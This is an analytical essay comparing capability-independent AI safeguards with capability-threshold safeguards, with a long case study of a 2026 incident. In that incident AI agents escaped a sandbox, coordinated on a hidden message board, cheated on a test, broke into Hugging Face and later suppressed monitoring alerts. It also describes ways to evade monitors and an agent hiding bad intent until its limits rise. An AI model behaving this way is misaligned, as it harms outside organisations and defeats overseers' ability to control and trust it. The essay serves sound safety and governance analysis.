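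Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard as agents improve. Suppose a clerk reviews 50 payment requests a day from an agent. If one request in 1,000 is bad, the clerk sees a bad one about every 20 working days. If a better agent makes only one bad request in 10,000, the clerk sees one about every 200 working days. By then the clerk has approved thousands of good requests in a row and is probably less likely to notice the bad one. If the clerk used to catch 80% of bad requests and now catches 10%, the company still makes fewer bad payments than before. But the clerk would do little to stop an agent that behaved well for months and then started making bad requests.

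Developers have begun to use AI for some of this checking. O'Rahilly and Kaviani describe an "auto mode" in which Anthropic's software checks an agent's actions before they run. Unlike a human reviewer, the software doesn't get tired, but whether it keeps up with a more capable agent depends on its own capability.

Programs also often hold more access than they use. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) compared the permissions that 940 Android apps requested with the ones their code needed, and found that about a third requested too many. Most of the developers seemed to be trying to follow least privilege and made mistakes because the documentation was poor. Deciding what access an agent needs is harder for its owner, because an app does the same few things every day, while an agent may be given new kinds of tasks.

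Security specialists make these mistakes too. The setup error in AISI's simulated network granted too much access. Over two weeks, AISI also used AI models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Two cases from one organisation can't show how common such errors are, but they make it hard to believe that an ordinary office will avoid them.

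People are also tempted to grant agents more permissions. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that each permission makes an agent more useful and increases the damage a mistake could do. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, adds that people have a natural incentive to check more capable models less, because they can get good work out of them while giving them greater autonomy.

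An owner can have sensible reasons to widen an agent's access. Suppose raising its payment limit from £500 to £20,000 would save £3,000 a year in staff time. If the current agent would make one bad large payment a year, costing £10,000 on average, the owner should refuse. If the next model would make one every ten years, the expected cost falls to £1,000 a year and the owner should agree, even though the worst single payment would then be 40 times as large.

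The weak point in that reasoning is the estimate of one bad payment in ten years, because it is based on the agent's ordinary mistakes. An agent that seldom misreads an invoice may still fall for a new kind of attack. A company can limit the damage by making wider rights expire unless someone renews them, and by removing rights that the agent hasn't used for a month. It can also set the highest limit where the agent's everyday users can't change it, such as in its agreement with its bank.

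### Would stronger barriers solve the problem?

Defenders can respond to better models by building barriers with fewer flaws, and better AI makes some ways of doing this easier.

A smaller enforcement layer has less room for flaws. In the earlier example, cutting the number of flaws from 20 to 2 lowers the better model's chance of escape from 88% to 19%, but the chance still rises with the model's skill. The enforcement layer also includes more than its core. The program that connects to the bank, the file that lists approved suppliers and the software that updates both can all affect whether a payment goes through, so they belong to the layer even if they run outside the core.

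Physical separation removes the channel altogether. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't send a payment, however many software flaws it finds, because exploiting them can't create a physical connection. The four Anthropic incidents show the risk of relying on a setting to keep the machine offline instead. People can check whether a cable is there more easily than whether a setting is right. An agent whose job is to read email needs a connection, so it can't be separated this way. Separation suits work such as testing a dangerous model or analysing a fixed set of files, but someone still has to carry the results out and decide whether to act on them.

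**Formal verification** aims to eliminate flaws in software. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the software should do, and prove that the code meets it for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, so a smarter attacker gains no advantage within the limits of what the engineers proved.

This method has remained rare because it takes so much work. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved the correctness of the small operating-system kernel that now enforces permission tokens for some agents. The proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code, while ordinary operating systems have tens of millions of lines.

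AI has reduced the work that formal proofs take. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company published in September 2026. Proofs about software tend to be less deep than proofs in number theory but full of tedious detail, and the code keeps changing. Tedious detail doesn't slow agents down, so proofs about enforcement layers should also become much easier to produce, though a result in pure mathematics is only indirect evidence of that.

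Once proofs are easy to produce, what they leave out matters more than the effort they take. The seL4 proof originally depended on the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) working correctly. In January 2018, researchers disclosed the hardware flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which let one program read data that the processor should have kept from it. A proof about the software alone would not have revealed them.

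The specification can also be wrong. Suppose engineers correctly prove that the enforcement layer never makes a payment above £500. An agent can still empty the account with thousands of payments of £499, because nobody specified a daily limit. The 454 computer-checked theorems behind McCann's own system have the same limitation. AI can write specifications too, but then a person has to check that they match what the company wants. This checking may become the slowest part of the work.

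AI-run security testing has the less ambitious aim of finding flaws so that people can fix them before an attacker exploits them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which has used successive Claude models to look for flaws in Firefox. Grinstead says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of its predecessor, Mythos 5.1.

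Fewer easy flaws remain, which favours the defender. But the software that Mythos 5.1 had searched evidently still had flaws, and a browser that Mythos 5.2 has searched may too. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 flaws that were already public, and it found 89.6% of them and missed about 190. If one model finds no flaws, that is therefore only weak evidence that the next model will find none.

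Testing gives good reason to expect ordinary software to get safer, as long as defenders get each new model first and fix the flaws it finds before attackers have a similar one. The cost needn't stop them, since at $168 per attack, a company could run an attack like the one on AISI's network against itself every week for under $9,000 a year, excluding the staff who fix the problems. It would need access to a version of the model with fewer restrictions, which OpenAI gives only to approved security users.

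### Has the mathematics behind encryption changed?

Some safeguards depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, not on the absence of mistakes. For example, an enforcement layer may sign its permission tokens so that an agent can't forge one without solving a problem thought to be too hard for any computer. In October 2026, AI systems refuted several assumptions about which problems are hard, so it's reasonable to ask whether such signatures are still safe.

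One of these was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Widely used signatures and encryption rest on other problems, such as factoring large numbers or finding short vectors in a lattice. The refutation also concerns how running time grows as problems become larger without limit, so by itself it doesn't give the time needed to find a key of a fixed size. Showing that a particular cipher had become weaker would require a faster attack on that cipher at the key length people use.

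The other refutations, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), are further from everyday encryption. They lower one running time from about n² to n^1.9992, which saves less than 2% for a billion items, even before counting any extra work the new method needs.

A company that worries about future breakthroughs on hard mathematical problems can avoid relying on those problems for many of its tokens. The enforcement layer can give each token a random 128-bit number and keep its own list of valid ones. The number has no pattern to work out, so an agent would have to guess it unless it stole the list or exploited a poor source of random numbers. Trying every number at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. Tokens inside a kernel such as seL4 don't need secret numbers, because the agent never holds anything it could alter.

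### Which controls depend most on capability?

The table ranks the main controls from most to least dependent on the model's capability. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above, and neighbouring rows could reasonably change places. The ranking doesn't reflect usefulness. For example, physical separation comes last because a better model barely affects it, but most companies couldn't run an office agent that way.

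| Control | What happens as the model improves |
|---|---|
| 1. A person judging the model's explanations | The work becomes harder to follow, and a long record of good work makes the person less attentive |
| 2. Training and instructions to stay within limits | Protection changes with each model; it improved greatly between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 but could get worse again |
| 3. Filters and AI monitors | Protection holds only if the filter or monitor improves as fast as the model it checks |
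| 4. Isolation built from ordinary software | It can hold for years and then fail once a model can find the remaining flaws |
| 5. Undoing actions after someone notices | The undo itself may be unaffected, but a better model can make a bad action harder to notice |
| 6. Narrow permissions in a small enforcement layer | Fewer flaws remain, but a better model finds more harmful combinations of permitted actions |
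| 7. Formally verified enforcement | Only hardware faults, untested assumptions and a wrong specification remain for the model to exploit |
| 8. Fixed limits held by an outside party, such as a bank's cap on daily payments | The model would have to compromise or persuade a second organisation |
| 9. Physical separation | The model has no channel to use unless a person provides one |

Training and instructions rank above isolation because they depend more on the particular model. When a company replaces its model, it loses everything the old model had learned about staying within limits and has to test the new one from the beginning. The sandbox remains in place with the same flaws, which the company can go on repairing. The ranking doesn't reflect whether each safeguard is getting better or worse, so the weakened-sandbox figures don't contradict it, even though conduct improved over the same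 months in which isolation got worse at containing the best models.

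## What did the 2026 Hugging Face break-in show about both approaches?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The incident exposed weaknesses in both approaches. OpenAI had relied on isolation to contain the agents whatever they could do, and it hadn't been monitoring them because it had underestimated their capabilities.

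Most of the public evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole incident, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on the METR investigation at OpenAI's offices for six days.

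### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

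Astra, which OpenAI later placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, although reports often merge the two stories. Another model in Astra's family gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, which adds to the confusion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on a shared service asking other agents for a missing file |
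| Late May | Agents reach the internet against the rules, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
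| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that someone had exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents to the break-in |

METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

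The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents had quickly found how to produce the right final answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they feared, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

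OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. METR's reading is more specific, but the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't give the investigators access to the research model.

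### Why was nobody monitoring the model?

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions and flag dangerous behaviour. It used them mainly on internal deployments of its frontier models and on large training runs, which it considered its highest-risk work, and did not run them on these evaluations. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, also said the company had underestimated its models' "real-world cyber capabilities".

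That is a clear failure for an approach that assigns safeguards by estimated danger, but a better estimate might not have been enough. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model's risks during development only at the Critical level. The company had no plans to release the research model, so the framework would not have required it to turn the monitors on even if it had correctly rated the model High.

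When safeguards depend on a capability test, developers also have to run the test before they know which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI lowered the safeguards to get an accurate measurement, so the model was least restrained when its ability was most uncertain. Testers do have to remove some safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack anything can't show how well it attacks. But a monitor that only observes the model would not have affected the scores.

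Testing one agent at a time could also have understated the danger. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports Alabi's view that each new ability an agent gains during a long task should prompt a reassessment. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to reassess the agents as soon as it knew they could reach the internet.

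OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's newer monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is probably somewhat generous, since OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitoring. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May and had investigated the alert of 27 June, but the test continued. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp the significance of the message board. OpenAI could have acted on those warnings without forecasting the model's abilities, because the agents were already breaking the rules.

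### Was the isolation really independent of capability?

OpenAI meant the sandbox to keep agents off the internet and away from one another, however capable they were. It resembled a capability-independent safeguard, but it met none of the three conditions such a safeguard requires.

The enforcement layer had exploitable flaws, some of them previously unknown. The checks also didn't cover every channel. Agents could leave messages for one another on the shared service without exploiting any flaw, because it was never designed to keep its users apart. Permissions were too broad, since many agents shared a login to that service. According to OpenAI, its controls balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". So even the strength of the isolation depended on an estimate of what the models could do.

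Saying that a failed control was never capability-independent is useful only if someone could have checked the conditions beforehand. Otherwise the same could be said of every control that fails, and the idea could never be proved wrong. Nobody could have ruled out unknown flaws in a large piece of ordinary software, but an engineer could have seen from the design, before any agent ran, that agents shared a service and a login. The case is therefore strong evidence against trusting a sandbox because it has held so far, and much weaker evidence against controls whose owners have checked the conditions.

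The repair in early July shows the difference. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, removed the shared login from new work and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents reached the internet again by another route, and they soon had a new board. The repair had closed known holes, but the same persistent model still had access to the same kind of service and still faced tasks it couldn't solve. After the break-in, OpenAI removed the service from the environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. That was closer to a safeguard that doesn't depend on capability, though it also stopped some legitimate work.

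The companies only partly recovered from the break-in. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials. But agents had copied some private data into public datasets, and neither company could be sure of undoing that exposure if anyone else had downloaded the data.

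Human defenders did better than the sandbox. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face spotted and stopped the break-in without outside help, days before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. This supports the earlier caution about cyber ranges with no defenders, although these defenders acted only after the agents had broken in.

### How far can one incident be generalised?

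The break-in doesn't show which approach is better, because both safeguards failed in the same environment and there is no comparison case in which only one was missing. It also doesn't show how often agents would attempt break-ins in ordinary use, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, told them to attack software, given some of them impossible tasks and let them work for an unusually long time. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers could cut attempts to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold.

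Some agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to join. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 700 attackers were only about 2% of them, but that was enough to break into Hugging Face. When a company runs this many agents, an attack can succeed even if most of them behave well.

One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. The incident shows that agents can carry out a break-in like this without anyone directing them, but one case gives little basis for forecasting whether another warning will come before something worse.

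### What did OpenAI change?

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for about two weeks. It says it held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. It also announced new rules, some of which apply to a model regardless of its capabilities.

| New rule | Where it applies | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes | Work that runs code from a model or another untrusted source | The kind of work |
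| Fewer standing privileges (access that accounts hold all the time) and fewer shared services | The research environment | Nothing; it is a baseline |
| Tighter network isolation | Higher-risk and untrusted work | A judgement of risk |
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools | Models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol | An estimate of capability |
| Monitoring of all other use with tools | Astra models | The possible Critical finding of 7 August |
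| The strictest security | Astra models and all cybersecurity work | The same finding, or the kind of work |

The monitoring rule closes the gap that mattered most in July because it covers evaluations and applies before release. The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rule would probably have covered it. But OpenAI has to judge whether each new model is at that level, and it got a similar judgement wrong in July. Comparing a model with a named one is easier than deciding whether it is dangerous, but an error near the threshold could still leave a model unmonitored.

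It is also less clear now who makes these judgements. The Next Web reports that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and gave the work to other teams. The change came too late to have caused the break-in.

According to OpenAI, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. For comparison, experts estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The expense of monitoring probably explains why OpenAI didn't extend the rule to every model, however weak.

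OpenAI also changed what staff must do after an alert. The system aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, they are then expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. A pause within an hour of detection would have been fast enough to interrupt the 13-hour spread through Hugging Face, provided the monitors had caught it.

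OpenAI also worked on the models' conduct. It built a simulated version of ExploitGym's hardest tasks with tempting targets nearby. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get at those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood.

### Later developments

The monitors also had gaps. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described several ways an agent could have avoided the monitoring that OpenAI used as of 21 July. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Monitors, like spending limits, fail if the agent can disable or edit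 them.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) states that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. That widens coverage, but whether a model is monitored this way still depends on its capability level. OpenAI promised in August to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, but the existing version was still in force in September. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of it dates from 2023.

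California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He wants a court to declare this a public nuisance, order OpenAI to change its practices, and make it give up any profits from them. As Boone describes them, these claims don't depend on whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. A court could find that OpenAI should have had better safeguards even if it had followed its own framework.

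Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The warnings in May and June support that claim for the escape from the sandbox, but less clearly for an attack against another company. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to reports it has published and safeguards it has strengthened since July.

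## Which approach suits which risk, and how can the two be combined?

Capability-independent safeguards work best where the owner of an AI system can limit what it reaches and undo most of what it does. Capability thresholds are more useful where the owner can do neither, as long as tests can detect the dangerous ability in time. The table compares five risks on these points. Its last column is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

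| Risk | Can the owner bound access? | Can anyone undo the harm? | Can tests detect a crossing in time? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions by agents | Usually, with permissions and spending limits | Often, if someone notices soon enough | Rarely matters for narrow jobs | Baseline |
| Dangerous advice to users | Only by limiting who uses the model | No | Partly; written tests are quick but predict real harm poorly | Low threshold |
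| Theft of model weights | Yes, by keeping few copies | No | Perhaps, but strong security takes too long to build | Baseline |
| Open release of weights | Not after release | No | Only before release, and users can add abilities later | One decision before release |
| Automated AI research | Partly, through computing power and approval of training runs | Partly | Poorly so far | Baseline, plus thresholds for slowing down |

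### Harmful actions by agents

Most agents do narrow jobs, and their owners gain little by waiting for a test result before limiting what the agents can do. The limits on the office agent cost little to run and cap possible payment losses at £20,000, whichever model the company uses.

Some agents need broad access to do their work. An agent that searches a company's network for security flaws has to reach most of that network, so its owner may depend on a sandbox to keep it from going further. A more capable model is more likely to break out of a sandbox built from ordinary software. The owner therefore needs to know roughly how good the model is at hacking, and can use a capability threshold to decide when to move the work to physically separate machines.

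### Dangerous advice to users

Permissions do almost nothing to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, but a developer can limit who uses the chatbot. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) proposes wider use of "Know Your Customer" checks, which banks use to identify their clients. AI providers would find out who gets access to high-risk capabilities, who ultimately controls that access, and whether later activity suggests misuse.

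Microsoft also wants stronger screening of customers and genetic sequences. But a model can give dangerous advice that doesn't require anyone to order DNA, in which case the developer has to rely on refusals and filters. Strict filters on every model would block legitimate questions from doctors and students, so it makes sense to reserve them for models capable enough to give dangerous advice.

The threshold should be low, because the harm is permanent and could be very large. If test results are inconclusive, developers should treat the threshold as crossed, as Anthropic did when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

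### Theft of model weights

A developer can keep model weights in a few places and check every attempt to copy them, but it can't get a stolen copy back. A capability threshold would be a reasonable trigger for stronger security if the developer could build that security quickly. But if the work takes two years and capability doubles every four months, capability will double six times before the security is ready. Even with continuous testing, the developer would have to start when its models are at 1/64 of the dangerous level. It would then be protecting almost every serious model it trains, so the stronger security would in effect be a baseline.

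A model stolen before it reaches a capability threshold could still cross it afterward. Goemans and colleagues list several ways to make a model more capable without changing its weights, and a thief can use all of them unmonitored by the developer.

Cost is a serious obstacle to protection against the most capable attackers. Anthropic now recommends this protection for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt it alone. *After Mythos*, from the US policy institute IAPS, suggests starting with a small pilot of secure inference, which protects a model's weights while it answers users. The pilot would test whether advanced security is feasible and what it costs. IAPS also wants the National Security Agency to help developers and data centres detect threats, on a voluntary basis.

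### Open release of weights

A developer can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, so it has to make the right decision before release. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in regulation.

The harm from openly releasing a model depends on more than its capability, because some attackers might soon get an equivalent model anyway. A government could forbid open release above a certain capability threshold, but that rule wouldn't account for this difference. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) works out who would have to wait for an equivalent model if one were withheld.

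Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, may be able to steal a model's weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders with few resources often can't do any of these. Withholding a model can therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

Suppose that a group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Compared with withholding the model, immediate release therefore adds an average of

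q × e^(−λt)

to the group's capability at that time, where q is how useful the model is to the group.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute for the model at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Under these assumptions, release would add 39% of the model's full usefulness for sophisticated attackers after one year and 50% for defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who misuse a model mainly because it is easy to get, would have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so release would add nearly 100% for them.

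These percentages still need to be weighted by what each group would do with the model. The next table does this for two equally capable models, one at finding software flaws and the other at designing pathogens. All the values are illustrative. The values for the two models differ only in how much a defender gains from full access, because people can often fix a software flaw in days, while a vaccine takes months to develop and then has to reach millions of people.

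| One year after release | Software flaws | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from defenders | 100 × 0.50 = 50 | 20 × 0.50 = 10 |
| Harm from sophisticated attackers | 80 × 0.39 = 31 | 80 × 0.39 = 31 |
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of being unable to recall the weights | 5 | 5 |
| Net effect of release | +4 | −36 |

With these numbers, the developer should release the first model and withhold the second, even if both are at the same level on its capability scale. The answer for a single model can also change over time, because release would add little for any group if anyone could already download an equally capable one.

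Developers also have options between withholding a model and releasing it fully. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The default safeguards may deter casual misuse, but a sophisticated user can remove them.

A head start helps only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts w years, the chance of this is

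μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)w))

where λ is the attackers' rate. Suppose defenders take six months on average and get a six-month head start. With an attackers' rate of 0.95, they succeed 52% of the time. An unlimited head start would raise this only to 68%, because attackers may find a substitute in the meantime. If defenders instead halved their average time to three months, a six-month head start would succeed 74% of the time. So helping defenders to move faster can be worth more than giving them longer.

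Commey's computer runs varied thirteen inputs, including the benefits of release and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights. Each of the four policies was best for some combination of values, and how often each was best depended strongly on the ranges chosen. The results therefore can't support a general rule for or against open release. They are more useful for showing what a developer should estimate first, such as how long each group would take to find a substitute and how many new people could misuse the model.

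The calculation also assumes that groups find substitutes independently. But a rival might publish a comparable model, making it available to everyone on the same day. Withholding would then no longer favour sophisticated attackers, at least among groups able to run the rival's model.

### Automated AI research

A developer controls the computing power its AI researchers use and can require a person to approve each training run. It can also delete a bad model, but it can't undo what rivals have learned from the work, and a flaw may already have passed into the model's successors.

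Thresholds have worked poorly here so far, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the July models showed. Checks before release can also come too late. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development.

It is safest to log the work of AI systems that do research, and to limit their permissions, from the start. Developers can also require a person to review the research after a set number of rounds, which they can count without measuring capability. Suppose each round of AI-led research makes the next model 20% more capable. Five rounds without review would make it about 2.5 times as capable (1.2^5), whereas a review after every round would limit each unreviewed increase to 20%.

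Human review may become a formality as the research gets harder to follow, so counting rounds isn't enough, and a developer also needs a threshold for deciding when to slow down. Microsoft proposes that governments set such limits in stages. People could keep directing AI-assisted research, but stronger safeguards and limits would apply as the systems became more autonomous, capable and risky.

### When is it worth waiting for a threshold?

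A company deciding whether to wait for a capability threshold before paying for a control can calculate how much waiting would save. Suppose, for illustration, that the control costs 2 units a month and the model crosses the threshold after month 8. Waiting until then saves the company 16 units.

But the company might notice the crossing three months late. If there is a 1% chance each month of a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is 10 units a month, so the delay costs 30. Waiting pays only if the chance of noticing late is below

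16/30, or about 53%

This assumes that the control would have prevented all the harm. If it would have prevented 80% of it, the company gives up only 24 units of protection by waiting, and the break-even chance rises to 16/24, or about 67%.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the possible loss.

| Possible loss | Cost of a three-month delay, perfect control | Break-even chance of noticing late, perfect control | Break-even chance, control that stops 80% |
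|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | Waiting always pays | Waiting always pays |
| 1,000 | 30 | 53% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.53% | 0.67% |

If the control is perfect and the loss is below about 533 units, waiting is better even if the company is certain to notice late. An agent that makes small mistakes with invoices might fall in this range. For a loss of 100,000 units, waiting is better only if the company is more than 99% sure of noticing on time, and the record of evaluations and forecasts doesn't support that much confidence.

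The calculation leaves out the 6 units the company saves by not running the control during the three late months. Including this saving would raise the 53% to 67% but the 5.3% only to 5.4%, so it hardly matters when the possible loss is large.

The time needed to build the control matters more. Suppose the control takes five months to build and the company starts only when it notices that the model has crossed the threshold. Even if it notices immediately, it goes five months without protection, at an expected loss of 10 units a month. The total expected loss of 50 units is about three times what the company saved by waiting.

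Governments face a similar choice with much less certain numbers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while delaying may leave people exposed to serious risks. A rule such as least privilege partly avoids the dilemma, because the case for it doesn't depend on forecasts of model capabilities.

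### A baseline with additions at thresholds

The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to give every system the protections that take few resources, and add those that take more once a model reaches a capability threshold. Keeping a bank password away from an agent takes almost no effort, so a company should always do it. Monitoring can use about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers, so a company might reasonably save its most thorough monitoring for more capable models.

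OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes during research. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For public release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. These stages are easier to identify than a level of capability, so their safeguards can serve as a baseline. OpenAI also has monitoring rules that depend on capability, which it adopted after the Hugging Face break-in.

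The weakness is that a model gets only the baseline safeguards if OpenAI underestimates its capability. Those safeguards therefore have to limit the harm until OpenAI notices that the model has crossed the threshold. In the cost example, a baseline that halved the monthly risk would cut the cost of a three-month delay from 30 to 15. The company saves 16 by waiting to add the extra control, so waiting would then be worthwhile even if it always noticed the crossing three months late.

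### Narrow access that widens only on evidence

A developer can also release a model to a few users first, or give an agent a few permissions at first, and expand access as evidence of safety accumulates. Anthropic started with a small group of users for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Narrow access can leak. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview on the day the programme began, through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The group reportedly gained use of the model rather than stealing its weights, so securing the weights alone would not have prevented it. The risk also grows with the number of partners. If each of 50 partners had a 2% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 64%.

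It is also hard to say how much evidence is enough. Suppose the office agent has made 1,000 payments without an error. If the payments were independent, its owner could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, errors would cost at most £1.50 per payment on average with a limit of £500, but up to £60 if the owner raised the limit to £20,000.

Those 1,000 payments also provide little evidence about how the agent will behave with larger sums. A higher limit gives criminals more reason to attack the agent, and an agent working against its owner might wait for that limit before acting. The owner can reduce this risk by raising the limit in small steps and lowering it automatically after a serious error.

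OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a similar order of access for cybersecurity, in which defenders get advanced AI before offensive capabilities become widely available. It says that AI currently gives defenders a brief advantage. This is the head start in Commey's calculation, and its value depends on how quickly defenders can fix their systems.

### Thresholds that start preparation early

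A threshold can trigger preparation before it triggers restrictions. The developer starts building safeguards when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, but users notice no change until the model gets closer. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work similarly.

In the cost example, preparation would avoid the expected loss of 50 units during the five months spent building the control. Suppose preparation costs 5 units and the company isn't sure the capability will ever arrive. Preparing is worth the money if the capability has more than a 5/50, or 10%, chance of arriving. A company can therefore prepare on much weaker evidence than it would need to restrict a model.

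The same reasoning applies outside AI companies. Microsoft recommends using the time between a frontier breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers might target. IAPS estimates that China's AI developers are seven to eight months behind the US frontier. If a hospital group needs twelve months to replace its vulnerable software, it has to start four or five months before the US breakthrough, so it needs a forecast of the breakthrough as well as a test that detects it.

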